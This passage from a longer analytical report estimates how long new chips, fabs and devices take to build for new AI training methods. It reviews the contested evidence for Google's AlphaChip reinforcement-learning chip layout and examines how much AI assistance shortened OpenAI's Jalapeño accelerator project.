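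Power is the exception, because a company that applied for a grid connection on the first day and waited seven years would get it at month 84, long after the chips were ready. For a newcomer with no data halls and no place in the grid queue, power could therefore cause a longer delay than chip design. The totals below assume that the company has a suitable site or has applied for a connection early enough.

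### Two milestones in four cases

Researchers reach the first milestone, useful experiments, when they have enough suitable hardware to compare the new method with the present one on modestly sized models. A few hundred chips may be enough.

The second milestone is having enough chips to train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 on the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, and that on current trends the largest training run in late 2027 would need the equivalent of 2.5 million. A planned Stargate site in Milam County, Texas, would provide about that many with 1.2 GW of power. So this milestone requires roughly a gigawatt of new accelerators. The requirement rises every year, although a more efficient method would need fewer chips.

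| Case | First experiments, low | First experiments, high | Frontier training, low | Frontier training, high | Longest sequence to frontier training (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Runs well on installed chips | At once | 3 months | 1 month | 6 months | Write software and free a cluster (1–6) |
| (b) New digital chip, existing process | 1¼ years | 3 years | 3¼ years | 5½ years | Design and first chip (24–36), volume production (12–24), installation (2–5) |
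| (c) More manufacturing capacity | At once | 9 months | 3¼ years | 5½ years | Build fab (24–36), ramp up (12–24), installation (2–5) |
| (d) New kind of device | 2 years | 11 years | 8 years | 21 years | Device to working chip (24–132), process development (60–96), ramp-up (12–24), installation (2–5) |

**Case (a)** has no hardware delay, only the time to write fast kernels and to free a large cluster from other work.

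**Case (b)** has a low first estimate because researchers don't need a large accelerator to test an idea. A simple chip could follow the 15-month schedule of Google's first TPU while work on the full design continued. Jalapeño's schedule is a recent check on the other figures. Shan and colleagues say design began in the middle of 2024 and tape-out was in November 2025, about 16 months after hiring began. The better-known figure of nine months must therefore be measured from a later point. By August 2026 the team had spent three months on bring-up, so the first samples arrived in about May 2026, nearly two years after the start. OpenAI plans to increase production gradually during 2027, with most of the output late in the year. With installation, the total is a little under four years, in the lower half of the range. Jalapeño is for running models rather than training them, and a new training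 chip may well take longer.

**Case (c)** starts with a finished design. If samples exist, experiments can begin at once. If the design has just reached tape-out, a fair upper estimate of the wait before experiments is nine months, the time Jalapeño took to go from tape-out to good benchmark results. The estimate for producing chips in large numbers uses TSMC's figures for a new fab, though an already prepared shell would shorten the wait. A first frontier cluster may not need a new fab. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that current production of high-bandwidth memory supports at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027, and a one-gigawatt cluster would use 4% of that. A company that can get that share is in case (b).

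A new digital chip and a new fab happen to take the same total time, so a company that started both on the same day could finish them together. But few investors would pay for a fab before the chip worked. If they waited for the first working chip, the two delays would add up to 62 to 101 months, or about five to eight and a half years.

**Case (d)** has the least certain figures. The low estimate assumes that a device already works in a laboratory and takes two years to turn into a test chip. The high estimate uses the eleven years that magnetic memory took to reach its first product. Both then add the five to eight years that gate-all-around transistors took to go from test chip to production. A device that needs few new manufacturing steps could take less time than the low estimate. The table has no entry for devices that never reach production.

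### Testing an idea before the chips exist

In case (b), frontier training comes two years or more after the first experiments. The gap is often longer, because researchers can test a digital method on GPUs before anyone has designed a chip for it. They can also simulate many new devices, though less reliably.

The earlier example was a method that needs a tenth of the present method's computation but runs on GPUs at only 5% of the usual efficiency. We will assume that the present method needs 2.5 million H100s for a frontier run, and that a chip made for the new method would run it as efficiently as an H100 runs the present one. A thousandth of a frontier run should be enough for a first comparison.

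| | Present method on H100s | New method on H100s | New method on its own chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test at a thousandth of frontier scale | 2,500 | 5,000 | 250 |
| Frontier run | 2.5 million | 5 million | 250,000 |

A leading developer can find 5,000 GPUs to test a promising idea, since each building at Abilene holds 50,000. If the test went well, the developer would know years before a suitable chip went on sale that the method needs a tenth of the computation, at least at that scale. To make its own sample chips, it would need about 17 wafers, assuming, as before, 15 accelerators per wafer.

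The GPUs could still run the new method at frontier scale, but the developer would need five million of them to match what the present method does with 2.5 million. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's entire Fairwater site to have about that five-million-GPU capacity when it is finished. A company might pay for that many GPUs if it expected the new method to outperform the present one later. Otherwise it would keep training with the present method until the new chips arrived.

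## Did reinforcement learning speed up chip layout?

Designing a new accelerator takes two to three years, and most of that time is spent on work that AI might speed up. The best-known attempt to do this is a Google method that uses reinforcement learning to arrange the large components on a chip. Google has used it in several generations of TPU and says it does in hours what takes people weeks or months. Researchers outside Google found that older software made better layouts in less time. Even if all of Google's claims are correct, a typical project would probably finish only a few weeks sooner.

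### How the method works

A large chip consists of dozens of blocks, such as memory controllers and computing cores, and engineers lay out each block separately. A TPU block contains up to a few hundred macros, which are mostly memories, and millions of standard cells, the small logic gates. Macro placement means deciding where the macros go. It is difficult because every macro takes up space that others could have used and affects how long the wires must be. In an article in *Nature*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, treated the task as a kind of board game:

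1. The software divides the block's surface into a grid, usually of about 30 by 30 squares.
2. It groups the millions of standard cells into a few thousand clusters, keeping connected cells together.
3. A neural network places the macros one at a time, starting with the largest. It gives each available square a probability, and the software picks a square at random according to those probabilities. Squares that would become too crowded are not available.
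4. After the last macro, a force-directed method places the clusters. It treats connections as springs that pull components together, and it pushes overlapping components apart.
5. The software scores the finished layout. The learning algorithm then adjusts the network to make high-scoring layouts more likely, and the next round starts with an empty grid.

The score, or reward, is

R = −(wirelength + λ × congestion + γ × density),

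where λ and γ set how much congestion and density count. To estimate wirelength, the software draws the smallest rectangle around the points that a wire connects, and adds its width to its height. For points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4), the estimate is 3 + 4 = 7. Congestion measures how much of the wiring space is taken in the busiest squares, and density measures how full the squares are.

The sum in brackets is called a proxy cost because it replaces what designers care about, such as power use and speed. A commercial design tool can take up to 72 hours to evaluate one layout, and reinforcement learning needs tens of thousands of examples. At 72 hours each, ten thousand evaluations run one after another would take 82 years.

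Mirhoseini and colleagues first trained the network on 20 TPU blocks for 48 hours, a step called pre-training, then allowed it up to six hours on each of five new blocks. On Ariane, a small processor with a public design, the pre-trained network settled on a good layout more than 30 hours sooner than one trained from scratch.

### What Google claimed

The article claimed that the method took less than six hours to produce layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". Google's TPU engineers supplied their best layouts of the same five blocks for comparison, which they had refined over several months. The next table totals the published results. A signal is late if it arrives after the moment the chip needs it.

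| Measure | Blocks where Google's method did better | Difference from the engineers' layouts over all five blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of the latest signal | 5 of 5 | 30% less |
| Total delay of late signals | 2 of 5 | 29% more |
| Area | 4 of 5 | 3% less |
| Power | 3 of 5 | 4% less |
| Wire length | 3 of 5 | 3% less |

These numbers support "comparable" better than "superior". A single block accounts for about 90% of the area saving and 80% of the power saving.

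Mirhoseini and colleagues also compared their method with two older automatic ones. RePlAce, from the University of California, San Diego, treats components as electric charges that spread out across the chip. It left three of the five blocks with timing or congestion problems that Google considered unacceptable. Simulated annealing, which dates from the 1980s, makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve its score. To avoid getting stuck, it also keeps some changes that make the score worse, but does so less often as it runs. Google's version of annealing used more computing time than reinforcement learning, but its layouts had 14% more wire and 24% more congestion. Critics soon asked whether Google had run these older methods properly.

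### The dispute inside Google

Satrajit Chatterjee, a Google engineer, and several colleagues tested the method and wrote a critical draft called "Stronger Baselines". They added two kinds of move and a better starting layout to simulated annealing, and gave both methods the same computing time. Markov (2024) reports in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* that annealing then usually produced better results sooner. On 17 public circuits from 2004, reinforcement learning did about 20% worse on wirelength. Markov attributes this partly to the coarse grid, which spreads small macros apart. The draft also reported that pre-training helped little on Google's own TPU blocks.

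Google refused to let the draft be published. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) quote an internal committee's finding that the draft's conclusions "are not scientifically backed by the experiments". They say that reinforcement learning, run with short scripts they gave the committee, did much better than the draft reported and beat the improved annealing. Outsiders can't settle this disagreement because Google has not released the TPU blocks.

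In March 2022 Google dismissed Chatterjee, who sued for wrongful dismissal. He alleges that Google committed fraud in how it represented the research while pursuing a large cloud-computing deal, and that it retaliated against him for objecting. He also alleges that people who reported to Jeff Dean, the article's senior author, led the committee that rejected the draft. Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct. They cite a Google investigator's sworn statement that Chatterjee suspected fraud but admitted having no evidence of it. In July 2023 a California court denied Google's request to throw out the case, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

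### The first outside test

Google released its code, called Circuit Training, in January 2022. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) used it to test the method on public designs. The San Diego team had to reverse-engineer two important parts because Google had released them only as compiled programs.

They also found differences between the code and the *Nature* article. The article set both λ and γ to 0.01, while the code used 0.5 and 1.0, and Google engineers advised 0.5 for both. A more serious difference was that the code formed the clusters using starting positions for all the components, taken from commercial design software. The article had not mentioned these positions, and using them noticeably improved the results in the San Diego tests.

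Markov ranks the methods in that study by layout quality, with a commercial tool from Cadence first, simulated annealing second and Google's method third. Goldie and colleagues replied that the San Diego team had not really tested Google's method. The table lists their main objections and the answers from Markov and the San Diego team.

| Google's objection | The critics' answer |
|---|---|
| The team did no pre-training, which is the method's main advantage. | Google had released no pre-trained network or training blocks, and its instructions said that training from scratch worked as well or better. |
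| The team used 26 collectors, the programs that gather training examples, instead of 512. It also used 8 GPUs instead of 16. | Google's own follow-up study indicated that more collectors only make training faster, and that 8 GPUs are enough for good results. |
| The team stopped training too early. | Google's instructions did not say to train until results stopped improving. Longer training improved some measures and worsened others. |
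| The test chips used old 45 nm and 12 nm processes. | The wirelength estimate scales with the size of the chip, so old designs are still a fair test of it. |
| The commercial tool was newer than Google's method and might have copied it. | Versions of the tool from 2019 onwards gave similar results. |

The lack of pre-training was the most important of these objections. Google presented its method as one that improves with experience, and Goldie and colleagues compared the San Diego test to judging AlphaGo, the Go program, by a version that had never seen a game. They add that the code had always allowed pre-training, which only requires running it on several blocks. But an outsider who pre-trained it without Google's blocks would still have been testing a different network from Google's.

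Outsiders could run a better test from September 2024. That month, Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* named the method AlphaChip and announced the release of a network pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks. Markov objected that without the pre-training data, nobody could check whether a test design had been among the pre-training examples. But such an overlap would have made AlphaChip look better than it was, so it can't explain poor results.

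### The updated San Diego study

In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, revised through late 2025), the San Diego team repeated its experiments with Google's network. They used 256 collectors and allowed up to 400 rounds of training, twice the number Google suggested. If training failed, they restarted it at least twice. They also improved their simulated annealing, which now ran 80 searches at once and regularly replaced the weaker ones with copies of the best eight.

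They tested three designs, Ariane with 133 macros, BlackParrot with 220 and MemPool Group with 324. Each came in 45 nm, 12 nm and 7 nm versions, the last based on a process model made for academic research. After each method had placed the macros, commercial software placed the standard cells and routed all the wires. The team could therefore measure finished layouts instead of relying on the proxy cost. These are the 7 nm results:

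| Design | Method | Wire length (AlphaChip = 100) | Total delay of late signals (nanoseconds) | Time to place macros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane | AlphaChip | 100 | 105 | 36 hours |
| | Annealing | 87 | 141 | 11 hours |
| | Cadence tool | 83 | 146 | 2 minutes |
| | Human expert | 116 | 82 | Under 12 hours |
| BlackParrot | AlphaChip | 100 | 1,449 | 58 hours |
| | Annealing | 82 | 425 | 10 hours |
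| | Cadence tool | 69 | 240 | 39 minutes |
| | Human expert | 73 | 357 | Under 12 hours |
| MemPool Group | AlphaChip | 100 | 629 | 113 hours |
| | Annealing | 99 | 941 | 10 hours |
| | Cadence tool | 85 | 225 | 65 minutes |
| | Human expert | 90 | 193 | Under 12 hours |

The Cadence tool produced shorter wiring than AlphaChip in all nine cases, and annealing beat AlphaChip on wiring in seven. AlphaChip did better on timing, with less total delay than annealing in more than half of the cases. AlphaChip produced shorter wiring than the human expert on two of the three versions of Ariane, but the experts did better on nearly all versions of the two larger designs.

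AlphaChip also used far more computing time. If one GPU counts as ten processors, which is Google's conversion, the 45 nm version of BlackParrot took about 21,500 processor-hours with AlphaChip, 900 with annealing and fewer than three with the Cadence tool. Training was also unreliable. The same program could succeed once and fail the next time with the same settings on the same machine.

The best evidence that the San Diego team ran Google's software properly comes from a 7 nm version of Ariane that Google published. On this design, the team got a proxy cost of 0.761 from AlphaChip, better than the 0.787 in Google's published run. Annealing reached 0.750, and its layout had 14% less estimated wirelength than AlphaChip's. The team also joined four copies of the design to make one with 532 macros, because Google had reported using AlphaChip on blocks with more than 500. AlphaChip took 189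 hours to lay out the larger design, while annealing took ten hours and produced 12% less wirelength.

Two of the new results favored Google. Starting positions from commercial software no longer made much difference, which agrees with a test by Goldie and colleagues on a TPU block. For the 532-macro design, training from scratch failed, while training that began with Google's pre-trained network succeeded. Pre-training made less difference on ordinary Ariane, where an untrained network found a good layout about as fast as a pre-trained one. By contrast, Google's follow-up study had found that starting from scratch took five times as long.

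In a separate experiment to test the proxy cost, the team took 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane with low proxy costs, completed the wiring and compared the rankings by proxy cost with the rankings by final results. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.40 for wire length and 0.09 for the total delay of late signals. Of any two of these layouts, the one with the lower proxy cost would have less wire about 70% of the time and less delay about 55% of the time. Goldie and colleagues had already responded to a similar result in the 2023 study. They said that a weak correlation is normal for machine-learning objectives, and that leaving out layouts with high proxy costs excluded most of the data. They have a point, since a measure can be good at rejecting bad layouts even if it can't rank the good ones, but a designer in the last stages of a project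 is choosing among good ones.

The updated study could not test AlphaChip as Google uses it, because Google pre-trains it on blocks from earlier generations of TPUs, and those blocks are secret. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*, Google advises outside users to pre-train on their own blocks as well. The San Diego team tried this with seven altered copies of the Ariane design and got worse results than with Google's network. However, the copies were made by flipping the design or shifting its connections, which gives much less variety than several generations of real chips. The team also left out a newer option that combines AlphaChip with another placement program, because it wanted to test the original claim.

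So the released version of AlphaChip loses to older software on public designs, though Google's internal version might still win on the next TPU. Google could reduce this uncertainty by publishing its own results on public designs. Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar* reports that the magazine asked Google and DeepMind for such results and did not get them. In it, Moshe Vardi of Rice University says that people can't call the claims wrong, but that Google could have published the evidence.

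### Google's evidence from its own chips

Goldie and colleagues describe an internal comparison from May 2020 that was closer to the conditions Google cares about. It tested reinforcement learning against human experts and two leading commercial tools on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked its layouts without knowing which method had made them. The methods were revealed only after seven experts had reviewed the rankings.

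Reinforcement learning produced the best layout most often, followed by the human experts. It beat one commercial tool on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. It beat the other on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4. Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the methods were equally good, a result as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur about 5% of the time, and one as uneven as 15 to 1 less than 0.1% of the time.

Because the ranking was blind, this is better evidence than a statement that engineers liked the results. But Google has published neither the layouts nor the settings of the commercial tools. It says that standard licences forbid public comparisons with those tools, though the San Diego team got permission from Cadence to publish the scripts it used. Without the layouts and settings, nobody can tell whether Google's result differs from San Diego's because of pre-training, the type of chip or how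 people ran the tools. The study also compared only the quality of the layouts, not how long people took to make them.

Google has also used AlphaChip in more of each new TPU. Goldie and colleagues count 10 AlphaChip layouts in TPU v5e (sent to the factory in August 2020), 15 in v5p (2021) and 25 in Trillium (2022). Google's Axion processor used another seven. Google DeepMind says MediaTek, a large chip designer, has extended the method for its own most advanced chips.

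Markov suggests that Google may have used AlphaChip on blocks that don't limit the chip's speed, as companies often use their own products even when they aren't the best. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd. They say TPUs are a multi-billion-dollar project whose engineers took a long time to trust the method, even after it was beating human layouts on the measures. Their account is plausible, and the growing numbers suggest that the layouts were good enough to manufacture. Neither shows that AlphaChip was better than well-run annealing or commercial software, because each block in a production TPU has only one layout, and nobody sees how layouts from the other methods would have performed.

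### Where the record stands

The journals have not settled the dispute. In September 2023 *Nature*'s editors added a note to the 2021 article, telling readers that its performance claims had been questioned and that they were investigating. The same month, Andrew Kahng of the San Diego team retracted his commentary published alongside the article, because new information about Google's methods had changed his assessment. A year later *Nature* removed the note and published an addendum in which the Google team described the method in more detail. Goldie and colleagues say the investigation cleared them, and quote an editor who wrote that "there is little that actually needs correcting". Markov replied that the addendum addressed none of the main concerns.

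Markov's article carries an expression of concern from its publisher, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which is investigating the article's content and whether its disclosures were adequate. Goldie and colleagues had complained that Markov co-wrote the "Stronger Baselines" draft and then presented it as separate evidence without disclosing his role. They had also objected that the 2023 San Diego paper was invited and not peer-reviewed. That objection no longer applies to the updated study, which an IEEE journal published in 2025.

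Both sides have something to gain. Google sells computing time on TPUs, and AlphaChip's lead authors have since founded a chip-design company, Ricursive. Goldie and colleagues point out that Markov held a senior position at Synopsys, whose tools compete with AlphaChip. Chatterjee is suing Google. Cheng and Kahng helped create RePlAce, which Google reported beating in *Nature*, although Kahng's first public response was to welcome the article. These interests are a reason to give more weight to results that others can repeat. The San Diego team published its scripts and test designs, and says that a reviewer and other researchers reproduced its annealing results. As of late 2025, the team knew of no published study from outside Google that had reproduced the claims in *Nature*.

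### How many weeks could it save?

Goldie and Mirhoseini (2020) first presented the method in *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they named the years it takes to design a chip as the problem. How much of that time AlphaChip could save depends on how long people take to place macros, and Google's figures for this vary. The *Nature* article gives months, and Google DeepMind later wrote "weeks or months". Markov notes that Google never divided this time into stages or said whether it included waiting and design changes. A slide from the 2022 meeting of ISPD, a conference on chip layout, gives the claimed time as six weeks, followed by "?!?". The San Diego experts took less than 12 hours per design, but they didn't have to satisfy a TPU team's requirements.

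Repetition probably accounts for much of the longer figure. An engineer makes a layout, waits up to 72 hours for the commercial tool to evaluate it, and then changes the layout or asks colleagues to change the RTL. Ten rounds would mean up to a month of waiting. AlphaChip saves that time only if its first layout is good enough. If the RTL has to change, placement and evaluation must be run again, whether an engineer or AlphaChip places the macros.

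Suppose that Google's claim is wholly right and AlphaChip's first layout always passes. Placement then takes about a day, including the evaluation, and nearly all the manual time disappears:

| Manual placement takes | Share of a two-year project saved | Share of a three-year project saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1% | Under 1% |
| 6 weeks | 6% | 4% |
| 3 months | 13% | 8% |

Different engineers work on different blocks at the same time, so saving six weeks on each of the 25 AlphaChip layouts in Trillium would make the chip ready at most six weeks sooner. The labor saved would total 150 weeks, or about 6,000 hours, which fits the *Nature* article's estimate that the method could save thousands of hours of human effort per chip generation.

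It might gain less than that. Verification continues while engineers work on the layout, and both have to finish before tape-out. If the layout was going to finish four weeks after verification, finishing it six weeks sooner brings tape-out forward by only four weeks. If verification was going to finish last, a faster layout doesn't bring tape-out forward at all. The gain could be larger when a late fault forces a change to the RTL, because the whole project may then be waiting for a new layout.

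Other layout work also remains. In the TPU project that Mirhoseini and colleagues describe, another company routed the wires in detail after placement and built the network that distributes the clock signal. The factory also still takes two to four months. And if the San Diego results also hold for TPUs, a company could save as much time with commercial software that places the macros in about an hour.

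Fast placement might save more time at the start of a project. Mirhoseini and colleagues argue that architects could try many more designs if they could quickly see a realistic layout of each one. A pre-trained network can produce a rough layout in less than a second. This could shorten the 6 to 18 months of planning or let architects choose a better design in the same time. Google has given no figure for the time saved or the improvement in design.

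A better layout can increase the available computing power without making chips arrive sooner. The five blocks in the *Nature* article used about 4% less power in total than the engineers' versions. If a whole accelerator improved that much, a data centre with a fixed power supply could run about 4% more accelerators. A new method that needed those chips would still have to wait just as long.

A chip for a new method would also be harder for AlphaChip to lay out. Google trains it on blocks from earlier TPUs, and many of these, such as memory controllers and network links, are similar to blocks in the next TPU. An accelerator for a new method could reuse such blocks, but AlphaChip would have few earlier layouts to learn from when laying out the new computing core.

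## How much of the design cycle can AI remove today?

OpenAI's Jalapeño is the best evidence so far that AI can shorten a chip project. OpenAI says it designed the chip in nine months with help from its own models. The same stages take roughly one and a half to two times as long in an ordinary project, and AI probably explains only part of that difference. Most of the wait comes after the design work, since the chip went to the factory in November 2025 and large numbers are not due until late 2027.

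### What the nine months cover

OpenAI's nine months and the 16 reported by Shan and colleagues differ mainly because the longer count starts at the first hiring. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) covers a talk by OpenAI's engineers at Hot Chips, an annual conference on new processors. It counts the nine months from the first RTL to tape-out, and dates the architecture concept to late 2024. Tape-out was in November 2025, so the team must have started writing RTL around February 2025, after spending about seven months hiring people and deciding what to build.

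| Date | Event | Months since hiring began |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Hiring and design work begin | 0 |
| Late 2024 | Architecture concept | About 5 |
| About February 2025 | First RTL | About 7 |
| November 2025 | Tape-out | About 16 |
| Early 2026 to May 2026 | First samples (sources differ) | 19–22 |
| August 2026 | Benchmark results, with a second version in the fab | About 25 |
| End of 2026 | First deployment (planned) | About 29 |
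| End of 2027 | Large-scale shipments (planned) | About 41 |

OpenAI describes the nine months as "from design to production" in a summary line at the top of its June announcement, but in the text below, it counts them only up to tape-out.

Jalapeño took about 12 months from concept to tape-out, 1.5 to 2 times as quick as the 18 to 24 months that Futurum Group considers fast. The timeline in *Communications of the ACM* allows about 18 months from RTL to bring-up. If the factory, packaging and bring-up take four of those, 14 months remain for the work before tape-out. Jalapeño took nine months for that work, which is about 1.6 times as quick.

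The advantage shrinks once manufacturing time is included. If the first samples arrived in May 2026, Jalapeño took about 15 months from RTL to a chip in the laboratory, compared with the usual 18. Google's first TPU, a far simpler chip, was in use in data centres after 15 months, without help from language models.

### From tape-out to December 2026

Accounts differ on when the first samples arrived. Shan and colleagues' account of bring-up points to May, but the timeline that ServeTheHome saw shows Codex, OpenAI's coding system, running in early 2026. A quick pass through the factory could have ended in February or March, which would fit the earlier date. Alternatively, the early Codex run may have used an emulator instead of the finished chip.

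The August benchmark results came from the first version, A0. The second, B0, was an upgrade as well as a repair. Shan and colleagues expect its changes to improve performance per watt by about 25%. It also has much better tracing, the circuitry that records what a chip is doing so that engineers can find out why a program runs slowly.

*Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reports that Broadcom began shipping Jalapeño in the three months to 2 August. These shipments were probably samples or other early units, because Shan and colleagues wrote in late August that it would be some time before OpenAI had anything beyond engineering samples. OpenAI told Axios to expect a limited number of systems in 2026 and more capacity in 2027 (*OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, 2026). OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production and was due to collect reliability data with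 data-centre partners until January.

Reuters' *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* (2026) reported on 2 December that OpenAI was in talks to put about 300 megawatts of Jalapeño chips in a data centre it would lease from SB Energy, which SoftBank backs. A rack of 128 chips and the rack of ordinary servers that controls it together draw about 160 kilowatts, so 300 megawatts could run at most 240,000 chips, and fewer once cooling is counted. Sina Finance's *OpenAI 商谈将其"Jalapeño"AI 芯片部署至* (2026) adds that SB Energy is still trying to borrow billions of dollars to build the site, and one source put the interest rate in the high teens. Another source said large-scale shipments would start only at the end of 2027.

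That date is consistent with the original plan. A month before tape-out, OpenAI (2025) announced that Broadcom would start installing racks in the second half of 2026 and finish installing 10 gigawatts by the end of 2029. At the same power per rack, that would be about eight million chips. The 300 megawatts under discussion are 3% of the planned 10 gigawatts.

### What AI did for Jalapeño

OpenAI reports that AI made parts of the chip smaller, sped up the design work, and produced software for the finished chip.

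The reduction in circuit size is the easiest effect to measure. OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI assistance cut the area of the matrix engine by 10% and that of the vector units, which handle most of the other arithmetic, by 8%. If the matrix engine filled a third of the chip, making it 10% smaller would free about 3% of the total area. ServeTheHome also reports a 56% gain over a human-made baseline on one multiplier circuit. These savings let the team fit more arithmetic into the same silicon, but they make a chip arrive sooner only if engineers would otherwise have spent months looking for them.

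Faster design loops can shorten chip lead times. Futurum Group quotes Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, describing such loops at a Synopsys event. He said engineers start hundreds of AI agents in the evening. The agents run verification tests and try to make circuits faster or smaller. They read the logs, work out what went wrong, change the design software's settings and run it again. Debugging takes up much of engineers' time, so this is a sensible use of agents. Ho also said using agents this way was "a lot less straightforward" than having an agent write ordinary software.

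The team started designing before the specification was complete. Throughout the project, it simulated workloads, changed the RTL, and checked the effect on area and speed. According to ServeTheHome, the team was still making major changes on the day it froze the RTL. This flexibility would help with a chip for a new method that researchers were still changing. The team also wrote circuits in XLS, a language that generates much of the detailed RTL from a short description. Some of the project's speed came from XLS, which is conventional software rather than AI.

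The help with software came mostly after the chip existed. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that within two months, Codex and the team had three models running well that were not in the original production plan. On selected parts of one model, AI-written kernels, some about 3,000 lines long, ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as kernels written by human experts. Another result concerns DeepSeek R1, one of the three models, which uses a form of attention for which OpenAI had no kernels. Shan and colleagues say Codex wrote them without intervention from OpenAI's kernel engineers. Throughput more than doubled at some settings in less than two weeks.

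All these figures come from OpenAI. Shan and colleagues watched some of the benchmarks run in the laboratory, so there is outside evidence that the chip works and is fast. Nobody outside OpenAI has checked how much design time the models saved, and nobody has designed the same chip without them for comparison.

### What Broadcom and the choice of chip explain

OpenAI attributes the nine months to three causes: close work between its hardware and software teams, Broadcom's experience, and its own models. It does not say how much time each one saved.

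Broadcom's share of the time saved could be large. According to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026), OpenAI did the core design, while Broadcom contributed its knowledge of connectivity and other areas. Broadcom also turned the design into a layout a factory could make and supplied the network switches. It had done similar work for several generations of Google's TPU, including packaging processors with memory. Shilov (2026), in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, points out that Broadcom reuses logic across its customers' chips, which saves design and verification time with or without AI.

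The choice of chip also helped. Jalapeño only runs trained models. Its matrix engine is a grid of multipliers similar to a TPU's, and the chip goes into a new system with no older software to support. OpenAI also knew exactly which programs the chip had to run, which a team designing for an unproven method would not know.

Broadcom's involvement can't be the whole explanation, though. Shan and colleagues note that Meta and Microsoft have worked on their own accelerators for much longer without success, and Broadcom has also worked with Meta. OpenAI's team, money, tools or decisions also made a difference. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told CNBC that how far the models had shortened the timeline "was very surprising to us", All About Circuits reports. This is some evidence that AI helped more than OpenAI had expected, though Brockman has a commercial interest in saying so.

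The figure of 1.5 to 2 times is therefore an upper estimate of what AI contributed to Jalapeño. OpenAI's second chip, already well into development, will be a further test, and Futurum Group suggests watching whether it arrives faster than the first. That comparison will be hard to interpret, because a second chip can reuse much of the first one's design and the team is already in place.

### Evidence from other projects

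Other companies report AI gains at nearly every stage of design, but few report a chip that arrived earlier. The table separates manufactured circuits from those that exist only in software.

| Project | Stage | Reported result | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's PrefixRL | Arithmetic circuits | Adders up to 25% smaller at the same speed | Manufactured, in the H100 generation |
| Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve | RTL | Unneeded bits removed from a TPU circuit | Accepted for a future TPU in 2025 |
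| Nvidia's NVCell | Layout of standard cells | Most of a year's work for about ten people cut to days | In-house tool |
| Synopsys' DSO.ai at Samsung | Physical design | 12% faster, 25% less power, 5% smaller | Customer result on a 2 nm process |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences' automated processor | Whole small processor | Designed in about five hours | Manufactured at 65 nm |
| Verkor's Design Conductor | Whole small processor | Designed in 12 hours | Simulated only |

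**AlphaEvolve** uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores them with automatic tests, and bases further changes on the best versions. Google DeepMind applied it to the RTL of an arithmetic circuit that TPUs use for matrix multiplication, and it found a simpler version that did the same job. TPU engineers checked and accepted the change. But Google DeepMind also reported that the ordinary software that turns RTL into gates had independently found the same saving. The finished chip would have had that saving without AlphaEvolve, so the example shows little beyond AI's ability to make valid changes to a heavily optimised design.

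AlphaEvolve did more for software. It made an important kernel for training Google's Gemini models 23% faster on average, which cut total training time by 1% without requiring new hardware. Google said such work took days instead of months.

**Nvidia's tools** have a longer record in production. PrefixRL uses reinforcement learning to arrange the logic inside adders and similar circuits, and Nvidia said in 2022 that the H100 generation contained nearly 13,000 AI-designed circuits. NVCell lays out the insides of standard cells, thousands of which a company has to redraw when it moves to a new process node. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said in 2022 that this used to occupy about ten people for most of a year, and that a couple of GPUs could now do over 90% of the cells in a few days. This is the clearest case of AI removing months of labour from a design task, but it shortens the project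 by months only if the rest of the work was waiting for the cells. A chip on an existing node can use existing cells.

The automated processor projects covered the whole path from a description to a layout. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' program learned a processor's logic from examples of inputs and correct outputs. The manufactured chip ran the Linux operating system at about the speed of Intel's 486SX from 1991. In late 2025, the start-up Verkor gave language-model agents a requirements document of about 200 words, and they produced a layout for a simple processor that met its speed target. The layout used the same kind of academic 7 nm process model as San Diego's tests of AlphaChip, so no factory could make it as it stood. Both processors are tiny compared with an accelerator that has hundreds of billions of transistors, and processors of this kind are among the best-documented designs.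 Even so, they show that agents can now link the design stages without people in between.

The companies that sell design software now also offer agents. Synopsys calls its line AgentEngineer. In February 2026 Cadence introduced an agent that writes RTL and tests, runs them and looks for the causes of failures, and claimed that it makes engineers up to ten times as productive. When the start-up Cognichip launched in 2025, it said its models would halve development time and cut costs by three quarters, but this was a target that no finished chip yet supported. Ricursive, founded by AlphaChip's lead authors, wants to design chips and AI models together. Its founders present this as a way to get more useful computing out of each chip in *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, an interview published by Sequoia Capital, one of Ricursive's investors.

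### Independent tests and the industry's record

Researchers have also tested language models on hardware tasks that vendors did not choose. In 2025 Nvidia published CVDP, a set of 783 problems in RTL design and verification. The best models of the time solved at most 34% of the code-writing problems on the first try. They did worst on reusing existing RTL and on verification, which take up most of chip engineers' time. In early 2026 a second benchmark, ChipBench, used larger modules built from several parts. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote correct RTL for about 31% of them. It scored about 13% on writing the reference models that verification engineers check a design against.

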